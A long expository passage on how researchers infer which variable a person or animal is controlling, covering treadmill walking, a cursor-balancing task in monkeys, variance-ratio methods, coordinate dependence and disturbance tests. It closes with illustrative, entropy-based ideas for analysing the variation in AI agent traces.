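The most natural rival to holding speed is holding position, for example by staying in the middle of the belt. Dingwell and Cusumano (2015) compared the two goals in *Identifying Stride-To-Stride Control Strategies in Human Treadmill Walking*. The goals look the same on average, because someone who matches the belt's speed over time also stays in roughly the same place, and vice versa.

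A walker holding speed and a walker holding position respond differently to an error. Suppose the belt moves 1.20 metres during each stride and a walker takes a 1.25-metre stride, ending up 5 centimetres too far forward. A walker holding speed goes back to 1.20-metre strides and stays 5 centimetres forward. A walker holding position takes a 1.15-metre stride to get back.

If people hold speed, their position should wander like a random walk, because it accumulates their small errors in speed. If they hold position, their speed should be strongly anti-persistent, because they have to offset each fast stride with a slow one. Dingwell and Cusumano simulated both strategies, each with exact correction and with overshooting. They also plotted each deviation against the change made on the following stride. A slope of −1 means the next stride removes the whole deviation on average, and a slope of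 0 means it removes none.

| | Exponent for speed | Exponent for position | Correction slope for speed | Correction slope for position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, holding speed | ½ or slightly lower | about 1½ | −1 or slightly steeper | about 0 |
| Simulated, holding position | below 0.1 | ½ or slightly lower | much steeper than −1 | −1 or steeper |
| People | slightly below ½ | about 1½ | slightly steeper than −1 | about 0 |

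On all four measures, people matched the simulations that held speed. The slope for speed is the least informative measure, because speeds drawn at random around a fixed average would also give a slope of −1. The results for position are more informative, since a walker trying to control position would not have let position errors accumulate.

People might still have been "lazy" about position, correcting it only near the ends of the belt. The plot of corrections would then be flat in the middle and bend sharply at both ends. Dingwell and Cusumano found it flat throughout the range that people used. However, most walkers kept to about the middle third of the 1.73-metre belt, so the data contain few cases in which someone came close enough to an end to need such a correction.

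The comparison also relied on the 2010 recordings, restricted to each person's preferred speed, rather than on a new experiment. A stronger test is to change the task's demands and see whether the exponents change too. Roerdink, de Jonge and colleagues (2019), in *Tightening Up the Control of Treadmill Walking*, projected walking areas of three lengths onto a treadmill, the smallest 1.2 times the length of a person's step. The 24 participants walked in each area with and without a metronome. Their speed was more anti-persistent in smaller areas, as expected if they were controlling it more tightly.

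Alternatively, the walkers may have added some control of position as the area shrank, since a smaller area gives people more reason to hold their position. In Dingwell and Cusumano's simulations, holding position also lowers the exponent for speed.

The metronome gave a clearer result. It added a second goal, to take each stride in a fixed time. Only one stride length satisfies both the beat and the speed of the belt, so walkers no longer had a line of equally good strides to vary along. As expected, stride times and lengths changed from persistent to anti-persistent. But the variance split hardly changed. With or without the beat, the typical deviation was about 1.20 along the constant-speed line and 0.73 across it, in standardised units. Anyone relying on that split would have missed the second goal, partly because Roerdink and colleagues first rescaled stride times and lengths to have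 equal variance, so the split could not show a general reduction in variation.

The exponents also have weaknesses. Kozlowska, Latka and West reanalysed the 2010 recordings in *Significance of trends in gait dynamics* (2020) and found average exponents of 0.82 for stride time, 0.74 for stride length and 0.47 for speed. They then fitted slow trends, lasting a little over 20 strides on average, to the stride times and lengths. Once they removed these trends, the exponents for time and length fell to slightly below ½. People were apparently making small corrections around a slowly drifting stride, rather than leaving deviations alone. The finding about speed still holds, because the trends in length and time moved together and kept the speed close to that of the belt.

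Kozlowska and colleagues also tested the analysis on artificial series with a known exponent of 0.40. The typical estimate was 0.43 with 260 values but 0.53 with 40, which would make an anti-persistent series look persistent.

The variable people control when walking depends on the task they have been set, so speed is not the controlled variable of walking in general. Dingwell and Cusumano point out that when people walk over ground, their speed, stride times and stride lengths are all strongly persistent. When they walk over ground to a metronome, only the stride times become anti-persistent.

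### Monkeys that nobody could instruct

A researcher can ask a person to hold a particular variable steady and check whether an analysis detects it, but cannot give an animal that instruction. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues therefore tested their analysis on people given known instructions before applying it to monkeys.

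The task was similar to balancing a pole. A cursor on a screen tended to run away from the centre, and the player moved one hand from side to side to keep it within 10 centimetres of the centre for six seconds. The cursor's velocity followed a simple rule:

cursor velocity = λ × (cursor position + hand position)

A larger λ made the task harder. If the cursor was 3 centimetres to the right and the hand 3 centimetres to the left, the sum was zero and the cursor stayed still. To bring it back to the centre, the player had to move the hand more than 3 centimetres to the left.

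Players could therefore succeed in two ways. They could keep returning the cursor to the centre, which the researchers call position control, or try to keep it still wherever it was, which they call velocity control. Recordings of people and monkeys seemed to show both strategies. In some attempts the cursor swung back and forth around the centre, while in others it drifted slowly or sat off to one side.

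Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a player with a noisy hand and a short feedback delay. One version of the player moved to keep the cursor close to the centre, and the other moved to keep the cursor's velocity low. Both were also penalized for effort. The two versions succeeded about equally often, so success rate could not be used to distinguish them, but the version that controlled position responded later and moved its hand more relative to the cursor.

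Twelve people then played the game. Six were told to keep the cursor at the centre, and six to keep it still anywhere on the screen. The two groups differed in the same ways as the simulated players, again with similar success rates.

The researchers judged each attempt by the cursor's typical distance from the centre and its typical velocity. Position control should give small distances for a given velocity, and velocity control should give small velocities for a given distance. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups, on simulated attempts only. It assigned an attempt to one of the strategies if its confidence was at least 95 per cent, and otherwise labelled the attempt uncertain. On new simulated attempts, it misclassified position control as velocity control in 6.2 per cent of cases and velocity control as position control in 5.5 per cent.

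Averaged over all of a person's attempts, the classifier's judgements agreed with the instructions that person had received. This is a good test, because the classifier had never seen human data. But a reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, noted that the classifier had put some instructed participants almost equally in both groups.

The researchers then applied the classifier to the players without instructions, six people and two monkeys. They classified one monkey as mostly controlling velocity and the other as mostly controlling position. Some of the people also leaned towards controlling velocity and others towards controlling position.

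Another reviewer objected that Sadeghi and colleagues had chosen the two strategies in advance to simplify the problem, rather than deriving them from the data. If uninstructed players switched between two strategies, their attempts should form two groups, but many, possibly more than a third, fell in between. The reviewer saw no real evidence of switching and no good explanation for the attempts in the middle. A third reviewer suggested that a single, simpler controller could produce both patterns if its gain changed slightly.

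The researchers replied that the difference between their two simulated players is itself a difference in gains, and that their model explains why each goal requires particular gains. They also varied the noise, the delay and the cost of effort, and none of these changes turned one pattern into the other. They accept that players may have mixed the two goals or switched between them, and they do not present their model as the "ground truth".

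The reply answers the objection about a simpler controller fairly well, but not the one about the choice of strategies. The test on instructed people shows that the classifier can usually tell position control from velocity control when a player is using one of them, but not that the monkeys were using either. The label "uncertain" does not help much, because it covers both attempts that are ambiguous between the two strategies and attempts that follow some other strategy. Checking a method on AI agents with known instructions and then applying it to an agent with an unknown goal would leave the same gap.

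### Goals that nobody listed

All of these experiments can rank only the goals that somebody thought to test. People standing up might have been stabilising some combination of head and trunk that nobody tested. The simulated walkers were all built to correct an error within one stride, although Dingwell and Cusumano acknowledge that a person could spread the correction over several. In the balancing task, many attempts fell between the two strategies, a sign that the list of candidates may have been too short. But a candidate can also score very well, without any such sign, when a better one is missing from the list.

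In the five runs with two fingers, the total force has a ratio of 97, far higher than the ratios for the left force alone or the difference between the forces. But the left force plus 0.8 times the right force is steadier still, with values of 8.8, 9.2, 9, 9 and 9 and a ratio of about 500. This sum would be the controlled variable if the person were trying to keep a steady turning effect on a lever, with the right finger four-fifths as far from the pivot as the left. An observer who had not noticed the lever would have settled on the total force, and the evidence for it would have looked overwhelming.

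A computer could search every possible weighting of the two fingers and report the steadiest. In these runs it would find one close to 0.8, whether or not there was a lever. With so few runs, some weighting is likely to look very steady by chance, so the observer would still need to examine the apparatus or collect new runs before treating that weighting as the person's goal.

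## What unequal variance does not show

The five runs with two fingers had a ratio of 97 for total force. That ratio depends partly on how the experimenter recorded the forces, not only on how the person pressed. Even with a sound choice of units, the variances can be unequal without anyone correcting errors in the total.

### The same attempts in different coordinates

Coordinates are the numbers an analyst chooses to describe an attempt. In *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis*, Sternad, Park and colleagues (2010) simulated an arm with two 40-centimetre segments, whose hand had to touch a diagonal line at any point. They generated 500 hand positions, scattered equally in all directions around a point on the line, and calculated the shoulder and elbow angles for each.

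As in the analysis of standing up from a chair, the angles can be relative or absolute. Here, the relative angle is between the forearm and the upper arm, and absolute angles are measured from a fixed line through the shoulders. If the upper arm points at 30 degrees and the forearm at 70, the forearm's absolute angle is 70 degrees and its relative angle is 40. Either set of angles can be calculated from the other, so they contain the same information.

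The variance ratio for the same attempts by the same arm was nevertheless about 2.27 with relative angles and 1.02 with absolute ones. On the usual reading, the first result means that the joints compensate for one another to keep the hand on the line, and the second means that they don't.

A posture that puts the hand on the line does so whichever angles the analyst uses to describe it, so the goal-equivalent set does not depend on the coordinates. But the method also needs a direction perpendicular to the set and a standard for equal spread, and both change with the coordinates. If someone draws a round cloud of points and two diagonal lines crossing at right angles on a rubber sheet, then stretches the sheet sideways, the cloud becomes an oval and the lines no longer cross at right angles.

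In the five two-finger runs, stretching one axis changes the variance ratio even though the finger forces stay the same. Suppose the left sensor reports tenths of a newton while the right one still reports newtons. The left readings become 40, 60, 50, 30 and 70, the total becomes left/10 + right, and the Jacobian changes from [1 1] to [0.1 1]. The same projection as before now gives a variance of 202.8 along the set and 0.099 across it, so the ratio rises from 97 to about 2,048.

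The pattern can disappear in other coordinates. Each run can be described by its total force in tenths of a newton and the difference between the fingers in newtons. Only the difference changes along the set, with a variance of 9.7, and only the total changes across it, with a variance of 10, so the ratio is now 0.97. Sternad and colleagues show that shifting, rotating and rescaling the axes can make any cloud of points round, with equal variance in every direction.

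Using the same sensible unit for every variable rules out such contrived cases, but it does not settle which kind of angle to use for the arm, since both kinds are in degrees. Sternad and colleagues see no principled reason to prefer one, except that absolute angles make the calculation easier. In their view, the nervous system might even scale each joint by its range of motion, so that 30 degrees counts as the full range of one joint and half that of another. They also cite evidence that people perceive joint angles relative to the space around them. Nobody knows which coordinates the nervous system uses, and finding out is one aim of this kind of research.

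The choice of coordinates involves an assumption about noise, because a ratio of 1 means "no coordination" only if an uncoordinated system would vary equally in every direction in those coordinates. An experimenter could check this for the fingers by having people press with one finger at a time. If the force varies equally for both fingers when measured in newtons, newtons are a reasonable choice. Without such a check, anyone who interprets a ratio above 1 is assuming the baseline rather than measuring it.

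A fall in goal-violating variance (V_ORT) is a safer comparison than the ratio itself because it survives a change of units, at least while the Jacobian stays the same. When the task variable is a single number, V_ORT is the variance of that number divided by the squared length of the Jacobian. The total force in the five runs has a variance of 0.1, so V_ORT is 0.1/2 = 0.05 when both forces are in newtons and 0.1/1.01 = 0.099 when the left force is in tenths of a newton. If practice halved the variance of the total, V_ORT would halve in both cases.

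Researchers have also tried rescaling the axes to make each person's cloud round before practice, then measuring how much it lengthens. Sternad and colleagues point out that this gives each person different coordinates, which makes people hard to compare. Using the first session as the reference is also arbitrary.

#### Using the order of the attempts

John and colleagues avoid the problem in their shuffleboard study by looking at how much of a deviation in one attempt remains in the next. Suppose that when the total force is 1 newton too high, it is on average 0.2 newtons too high on the next attempt, while 0.9 of a shift in force from one finger to the other remains. These fractions are the same whether force is measured in newtons or tenths of a newton, because the units cancel.

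A matrix B turns the current deviation into the expected next one. A change of coordinates T replaces B with TBT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues, here 0.2 and 0.9, are the fractions of a deviation expected to remain at the next attempt, and each applies to a direction in which a deviation shrinks without turning. The approach works only when each attempt can respond to the previous one.

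Analysing the order of attempts is not enough by itself. In *Directionality in distribution and temporal structure of variability in skill acquisition*, Abe and Sternad (2013) had thirteen people make 180 virtual throws a day for six days. They projected the throws onto a line, rotated the line in 100 small steps, and measured at each angle how strongly successive throws were related. The strength of the relation depended on the angle, and this dependence grew with practice. But the angles that stood out differed from the directions along and across the goal-equivalent set, and the pattern depended on how the researchers scaled the axes. An analyst who measures persistence only along and across the set may therefore miss the directions in which people correct their throws.

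### Measuring variation by its effect on the result

Sternad and colleagues' remedy is to measure variation by its effect on the result. The distance by which a throw misses, for example, is the same however the analyst describes the arm. Their tolerance-noise-covariation method estimates how much smaller the average error would be if one feature of the attempts were as good as possible.

They explain it with a virtual version of skittles, in which a ball hangs on a string from a post and the player swings it around the post to hit a target on the other side. The angle and speed of the arm at release determine the ball's path, and the error is the shortest distance between that path and the target. On a graph of angle against speed, the releases with zero error form a curve, and a day's throws form a cloud near it.

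The tolerance cost measures how much a better location would reduce the average error. The analyst moves the whole cloud around the graph without changing its shape and finds the place with the lowest average error. Location matters because, as in the shuffleboard game, the same variation causes less error in some parts of the curve than in others. For the noise cost, the analyst leaves the cloud where it is and shrinks it towards its average. For the covariation cost, the analyst keeps all the angles and speeds but pairs them differently, for example by combining the angle of one throw with the speed of another, and searches for the pairing with the lowest average error. Each cost is the actual average error minus the lowest one found.

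The same calculations work for the two fingers if the error is the distance of the total from 10 newtons. The table gives the results for the original five runs, the version in which the left finger always presses one newton harder, and the version in which the same finger forces are badly paired. All values are in newtons.

| Runs | Average error | Tolerance cost | Noise cost | Covariation cost |
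|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Left finger 1 N harder | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Badly paired | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The first two rows both have a variance ratio of 97, but their tolerance costs differ, because moving the second cloud by one newton removes most of its error. In the badly paired runs, re-pairing the forces would reduce the average error from 2.6 to 0.2 newtons. The costs don't add up to the average error, because shrinking the cloud and re-pairing the forces can remove the same error.

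In the simulated pointing task, switching from relative to absolute joint angles left the tolerance cost at 0.48 millimetres and the noise cost at 5.91 millimetres, but reduced the covariation cost from 4.25 millimetres to 0.08. The covariation cost depends on the choice of coordinates because re-pairing exchanges one coordinate at a time. If an analyst describes the badly paired finger runs by their total and difference, exchanging the differences leaves every total unchanged, so the covariation cost drops from 2.4 to 0. Sternad and colleagues suggest first rotating the axes so that the goal-equivalent set runs diagonally between them, though they accept that this may not remove the dependence completely.

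Real throws gave more encouraging results. The researchers analysed 2,880 throws that one expert player made over 16 days, describing each throw first by the angle and angular velocity of the arm at release and then by two components of the hand's velocity. The tolerance costs under the two descriptions differed most on the first day, when the throws were widely scattered, and were nearly identical from about the tenth day. The other two costs were also similar in both descriptions, and all three showed the same trends.

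The remedy works best when the goal is already known. Each cost is in the units of a particular result, such as millimetres for hand position or degrees for the direction of a pistol barrel, so comparing the costs of two candidate goals would not show which one a person was pursuing.

### Why a controller would leave some errors alone

Even with well-chosen coordinates, a high ratio needs an explanation. The usual one is the minimal intervention principle, that a controller should correct only the errors that affect its goal. The simulated treadmill walkers were based on this principle, and *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) derives it as a property of the best possible feedback controller. Correcting a harmless deviation would take effort and could add noise, because muscles become noisier as the signals that drive them grow.

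The argument depends on the cost-to-go, which is the lowest expected total cost, counting both errors and effort, that the controller can achieve from its present state to the end of the task. Todorov and Jordan call a deviation redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged. They show that, for a broad class of systems and for small deviations, the best controller does not correct redundant deviations but acts to reduce those that raise the cost-to-go.

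In the two-finger task, suppose the left finger presses 2 newtons too hard and the right finger presses as usual, so the total is 2 newtons too high. If effort grows with the square of each change, the correction that takes the least effort removes 1 newton from each finger, for an effort of 1² + 1² = 2. Removing both newtons from the left finger would take an effort of 2² = 4. After the easier correction, the total is right, but the left finger is still 1 newton above usual and the right finger is 1 newton below. Many such corrections spread the attempts along the goal-equivalent line.

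Todorov and Jordan simulated a similar task with two points that moved along a line, each driven by its own noisy force. In one version, the points started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, anywhere on the line. They always stopped close together, but where they stopped varied considerably. In another version, the midpoint between them had to end at zero, and their final positions varied mainly in ways that kept the midpoint near zero. The simulations show that a goal combined with economical correction is sufficient to produce unequal variance, but they don't show that either is necessary.

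### The same pattern without correction

A marble in a gutter rolls along it far more easily than it climbs the sides. If someone shakes the gutter and records the marble's position many times, the positions will spread out along the gutter and hardly at all across it. The marble has no goal and corrects nothing, so this pattern comes from the shape of the gutter alone.

Muscles can have a similar effect on an arm. Tensing opposing muscles at the same time, called co-contraction, makes the joint stiffer. Berret and Jean (2020), in *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, simulated arms whose muscle commands were fixed before the movement began. In one simulation, a forearm balanced upright for five seconds with no information about its position. Without co-contraction, noise and gravity would have toppled it in about one second.

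Berret and Jean then had a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles point to a line. The plan minimised effort and variation across the line, but the arm did not sense or correct errors during the movement. The end points still varied more along the line than across it. They call this a "no intervention principle".

Here the planner set the muscle tension according to which variation mattered, so the goal still shaped the scatter. But the scatter does not show that anything was monitoring the hand and correcting it. Anatomy also affected the scatter. In a different reaching task, the researchers found that no combination of muscle activity could make their simulated arm stiffest in exactly the direction the task required. A body that is naturally stiffer in some directions could therefore produce unequal variance with respect to a goal it was not pursuing.

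Berret and Jean propose a test with people who have lost the sense of where their limbs are. They would see the arm and the target line before each movement but not the arm during it. If their end points still spread out along the line, the pattern does not need feedback about the arm.

Even when feedback is at work, several mechanisms can lengthen the cloud together, and simulations of pointing with a redundant arm suggest three. The brain may control only the combinations of joint movements that move the hand, so random fluctuations in its commands build up in the other combinations. Muscles also add noise, which reflexes only partly remove. Finally, when joints such as the elbow and wrist drift without moving the hand, the brain may update its commands to match the new posture instead of reversing the drift. A variance ratio cannot separate these mechanisms, but researchers can do so in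 a simulation by switching them off one at a time.

### Harmless variation that people correct

The inference can also fail in the opposite direction, when people control a variable whose variance is large. In *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables* (Rácz and Valero-Cuevas, 2013), twelve people held a small object still with the thumb, index finger and middle finger for 68 seconds at a time, while sensors recorded how hard each digit pressed.

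Three combinations of forces describe almost everything the digits can do in this grip. The object stays in place when all three digits squeeze harder together, or when either the index or middle finger presses harder while the other eases off. It accelerates when the thumb presses harder while both fingers ease off. This last combination accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of the variance, as expected under the minimal intervention principle.

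The researchers then examined how the forces changed over time, using detrended fluctuation analysis as in the treadmill studies. They analysed the forces without first taking a running total, so the exponents have a different meaning here. An exponent of ½ means that the force drifts uncorrected, like a random walk. Lower values mean that changes tend to reverse, and higher values mean that they tend to continue.

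| Change in forces | Effect on the object | 1–50 ms | 250–500 ms | 3.5–7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three squeeze harder | None | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Index and middle finger trade force | None | about 0.5 | 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Thumb presses harder, fingers ease off | Accelerates it | about 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

People corrected both kinds of harmless variation, though they took several seconds to correct the overall squeeze. They did not correct the harmful kind within the first 50 milliseconds. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas regard these results as counterexamples to the minimal intervention principle. They propose placing variables on a scale from weak to strong control instead of dividing them into controlled and uncontrolled.

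The absence of early correction is weak evidence for this, since no controller can respond to an error before nerve signals about it arrive. The correction of the overall squeeze is also ambiguous. In half of the trials, people saw the total force on a screen and were asked to keep it at a target, which made it part of the goal, and the averages include those trials. Even without the screen, people have reason to control the total force, because squeezing too weakly risks dropping the object and squeezing too hard is tiring.

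The way people shift force between the index and middle fingers is better evidence, because it changes neither the object's motion nor the total on the screen. A defender of the principle could reply that this variation matters because it has some hidden cost, such as fatigue in one finger. Todorov and Jordan's definition allows that, because the cost-to-go includes effort. But if a researcher can explain any unexpected correction by adding another cost, the principle becomes hard to test. A claim about degree is easier to defend, because people corrected the harmful variation more strongly than either harmless kind once they had time to respond.

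### Disturbing a variable to see whether it returns

A variable may be steady because something holds it in place or because nothing has disturbed it. *Assessing running stability* (Kettner, Fleischmann and Stein, 2026), a review of 43 studies of running, warns that variability and stability are different properties, although researchers often treat high variability as a sign of poor stability. A more direct test of whether a system holds a variable steady is to push the variable away from its usual value and see whether the system brings it back.

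William Powers made this idea central to perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour as an attempt to keep what one perceives in a chosen state. *Control blindness*, an account of the theory, gives the example of someone in a shower. If the water turns colder, the person turns the hot tap until the temperature is right again. An observer would see the tap move a lot while the temperature stays roughly the same.

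*To Mix or Not To Mix?*, a discussion of research methods in psychology, describes Powers's test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it repeatedly and watches whether the person cancels the effects. If they do, the guess gains support; otherwise the experimenter rejects it and tries another.

In the two-finger task, the test could distinguish control of the total force from control of the turning effect on a lever (the left force plus 0.8 times the right), although both quantities had very high variance ratios. Suppose both fingers press with 5 newtons, a motor then raises the left reading to 7, and the person can compensate only with the right finger. Someone controlling the total would reduce the right force to 3 newtons to restore the sum of 10, while someone controlling the turning effect would reduce it to 2.5, because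 7 + 0.8 × 2.5 equals the original 9. The result also does not depend on the coordinates, since a total that returns to 10 newtons does so in any units.

In the treadmill studies, researchers learned a good deal from the small errors that walkers made by themselves. *Living Control Systems*, a review of perceptual control theory, holds that a controlled variable can only be identified by disturbing it, which is too strong if it means that an experimenter has to apply the disturbance. The advantage of a deliberate push is that the experimenter knows when it started, how large it was and which variable it affected.

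#### Disturbing a reach without moving the arm

When an arm resists a mechanical push, the resistance may come from stiff muscles rather than from a response to the error. Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* by disturbing the sense of the arm's position instead. Vibrating a muscle makes it seem longer than it is, so vibrating the biceps makes the elbow seem straighter. The vibration does not move the hand, so any difference in the muscles' output has to come from the misleading signal.

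Nine people, unable to see their hand, reached 20 centimetres to a target that was either 1 centimetre or more than 30 centimetres wide. When the researchers vibrated a muscle, a robot kept the hand on a straight path and measured how hard the hand pushed sideways. A sideways error could easily make the hand miss the narrow target but hardly mattered for the wide one.

When people reached away from the body while their biceps was vibrated, they pushed sideways with 3.6 newtons for the narrow target and 2.3 for the wide one. When they reached towards the body while their triceps was vibrated, the forces were 2.4 and 1.5 newtons. On average, the corrections were 34 to 37 per cent smaller for the wide target. The difference appeared about 100 milliseconds after the vibration started, which the researchers consider too early for a voluntary response. Since the vibration was the same for both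 targets, the difference is good evidence that the goal affected the correction.

However, almost two-thirds of the correction remained when sideways position was irrelevant. Keyser and colleagues discuss two possible explanations. Fast reflexes may respond in the same way whatever the target. Alternatively, because the hand has to come to rest at the target, any sideways motion must stop eventually, and stopping it takes less effort if the correction starts early. They suggest telling people to reach through the target without stopping, which should shrink the corrections further if the second explanation is right and leave them unchanged if the first is.

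#### What a successful correction establishes

An experimenter who tested only the wide target would have seen people resist sideways errors and might have concluded that sideways position was part of their goal. Comparing the two targets prevented this mistake. A single disturbance can show that something opposes a deviation, but the experimenter has to change the task to show that the opposition depends on the goal.

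Passive systems can also pass the test. A marble pushed up the side of a gutter rolls back to the bottom. The experimenter therefore has to compare what happens after a push with what would happen if the system made no active response. Timing helps with an arm, because stiff muscles resist immediately, while the slower responses through the brain begin about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a push. Timing helps less when the experimenter doesn't know how the system works.

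A controlled variable may also be only a means to something else. *Living Control Systems* describes the knee-jerk reflex as control of muscle length. The doctor's hammer stretches a thigh muscle, the muscle contracts to resist the stretch, and the leg kicks. By Powers's test, muscle length is a controlled variable, but nobody would call it the patient's goal. Similarly, the person in the shower controls the water temperature while trying to get clean.

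A person can fail the test and still have the goal. Someone who wants warm water may not notice a small change in temperature, or may be unable to reach the tap. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* lists what the experimenter has to establish, including what the person can perceive, how the person can control it, and which disturbances are acting on it. An uncorrected disturbance counts strongly against a candidate goal only once the experimenter has established these things.

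Finally, disturbances can change the behaviour an experimenter wants to study. Berret and Jean discuss experiments in which a robot pushed people's hands further off course whenever they strayed from a straight path. People learned to stiffen their arms, and kept doing so when the robot unexpectedly stopped pushing. Frequent disturbances may reveal how people behave when they expect a push, rather than how they usually behave. Keyser and colleagues reduced this risk by vibrating a muscle in only a quarter of the trials and mixing those trials among the others, so people had less chance to prepare.

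## Applying the split to the traces of an AI agent

Motor researchers can split variation because they measure the same variables in every attempt. For example, *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) measured the same set of joint angles each time people steered a cursor with their fingers, and used one matrix to relate those angles to the cursor's position.

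An agent's trace has no fixed list of variables, since one run may contain three tool calls and another seven. Actions such as "look up the customer" and "look up the order" can't be averaged. We also can't compute a Jacobian, because most choices cannot change by a small amount. Changing one digit in a payment call changes the refund, but rewriting the whole closing message does not.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work that applies the motor-control split to language-model agents. The closest uses all involve continuous quantities. *Modeling Human-Human Collaboration* (2021) applied the uncontrolled manifold method to a simulated rule for four partners who jointly produce a force. In both the simulation and the experiment with people, about 90 per cent of the variance lay along the goal-equivalent set. The share would be 75 per cent if the four forces varied equally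 in every direction. *SynIL* (2026) trained programs to imitate demonstrations, using a measure of synergy as a reward. Some of the demonstrations came from neural networks that had learned to control movement. The paper also cites a 2020 finding by Chai and Hayashibe that synergy increases as such networks learn.

Splitting the variation in traces therefore requires replacing the average, the projection and the Jacobian. The replacements below are illustrative analogies with invented numbers, except where they come from a named study. Nobody has validated them as a method for agents.

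### Traces that pass the same check

The goal-equivalent set is the easiest part to apply to agent traces. A success check takes a finished run and returns a result, such as "40 dollars refunded" or "pass". The goal-equivalent set for a result contains every trace for which the check returns that result. In the invented refund case, every trace that ends with a 40-dollar refund belongs to the set, regardless of its length or what the agent looked up.

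This is simpler than the arm in one respect, because running the check determines whether a trace belongs to the set, without a tangent line or any other approximation. But the check doesn't give a distance between traces, so an analyst can no longer use variance to measure spread.

Entropy can take its place. The entropy of a set of possibilities is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed, on average, to find out which one occurred. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely routes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a route that the agent always takes has an entropy of 0. For possibilities with probabilities p, the formula is

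H = −Σ p log₂ p

If the path an agent takes settles the outcome, the entropy splits exactly:

H(path) = H(outcome) + H(path | outcome)

The last term is the entropy that remains in the path once the outcome is known. Someone can identify the path by first asking how the run ended and then asking which of the paths with that ending the agent took. The number of questions needed to identify the path is the sum of the numbers needed for these two steps.

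Suppose an agent runs ten times on the 40-dollar refund. In four runs it looks up the customer, then the order, and refunds 40 dollars (route A). In four it looks up the order first and also refunds 40 dollars (route B). In the other two it follows the same steps as route A but refunds 48 dollars (route C). Treating these shares as probabilities gives

H(path) = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.52 bits

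H(outcome) = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits

H(path | outcome) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 bits

The 0.72 bits correspond to goal-violating variation and the 0.80 bits to goal-preserving variation. The 0.80 bits come entirely from the eight correct runs, which split evenly between two routes and so have 1 bit of entropy. The two wrong runs took the same route and add nothing. If they had taken different routes to the same wrong refund, they would also have increased the 0.80 bits, so an analyst who cares only about success should report the entropy among successful runs separately.

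Unlike the variance ratio, entropy does not change when the choices are renamed or measured in different units. But it ignores how far apart the choices are, which variance takes into account. Refunding 4,800 dollars in two runs would give the same 0.72 bits as refunding 48 dollars.

An agent that wrongly refunds 48 dollars in all ten runs has an outcome entropy of zero, as does an agent that is always right. An agent with two correct runs and eight wrong ones has an outcome entropy of 0.72 bits, the same as the agent above with eight correct runs. The motor method had the same problem when it measured deviations from the average run. The remedy is similar here, in that the success rate has to be reported alongside the entropies.

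*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a step has high entropy but is safe when the agent is choosing among several equally good actions, and that the agent can be confidently wrong at a step with low entropy. Adding up the entropy of every step therefore does not estimate the chance of success.

The closest existing proposal is Arigbabu's (2026) *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, which compares the entropy of paths with the entropy of outcomes over repeated runs. Arigbabu describes moderate path entropy with low outcome entropy and a high success rate as a common desirable pattern, because the agent can adapt its procedure without changing the outcome. This is the same idea as goal-preserving variation, though Arigbabu sets the two entropies side by side instead of splitting one into parts. The two tests used only 72 artificial traces with known patterns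 and six real runs, with no task repeated on the same system. Arigbabu reports path entropies and success rates but no outcome entropies, so the comparison remains untested.

Motor researchers have also used entropy. In *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states*, Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues (2021) had 36 people balance simulated pendulums of eight lengths by pressing two keys. The researchers measured the entropy of the pendulum's states (its angle and speed) and the entropy of the person's key presses in a given state. Better balancing went with less varied states and more varied key presses (rank correlations of −0.98 and 0.94), which resembles reaching a steady outcome by flexible means.

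But those correlations combine all eight pendulums, so they partly reflect the difference between easy and hard pendulums. The second correlation may also be partly an artefact. The researchers sorted about 7,000 moments per trial into 72,000 possible states. When a pendulum swings wildly, it visits many states only once, and a state with a single key press has zero entropy even if the person might have pressed a different key on another visit.

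### Locating the choices that matter

Without a Jacobian, an analyst also needs another way to find which choices are most closely tied to the outcome. One way is to measure how much knowing each choice reduces the entropy of the outcome.

In each of the ten refund runs, the agent first chooses which record to open. All four runs in which it opened the order first ended with the right refund. Of the six in which it opened the customer record first, four were right and two were wrong, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Averaged over all ten runs, 0.55 bits remain after the first choice. The first choice therefore accounts for 0.17 of the initial 0.72 bits, and the amount in the payment call accounts for the rest.

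The 0.17 bits do not show that opening the customer record first causes wrong refunds. There were only two wrong runs, and both could easily have begun that way by chance. Even if the association were reliable, changing the first lookup might not change the refund.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, looked for such associations on a larger scale. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three models on three sets of agent tasks. They used a text encoder to turn each action, and each response from a tool or user, into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. Then they trained simple classifiers on some runs of a task to predict whether the other runs succeeded.

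The researchers scored the predictions by how often a successful run received a higher rating than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best simple classifier scored between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and the type of task. Several of the good classifiers used only the average of all the numbers in a run, ignoring the order of the steps. So for many of these tasks, what an agent did and saw helped predict success even without the order.

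These classifiers can roughly replace the missing Jacobian because they identify the directions in which successful and failed runs differ. But unlike a Jacobian, which gives the effect of a change, a classifier may rely on a consequence of failure, such as an apology near the end of the run. Distances between the encoder's numbers also depend on the encoder, so an analyst who computed variances from them would have the same coordinate problem as with the arm.

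Gill and colleagues first ran each task ten times and dropped it if all ten runs succeeded or all ten failed, because a classifier needs examples of both. Their approach therefore provides no information about an agent that always makes the same mistake.

### Choices that compensate for one another

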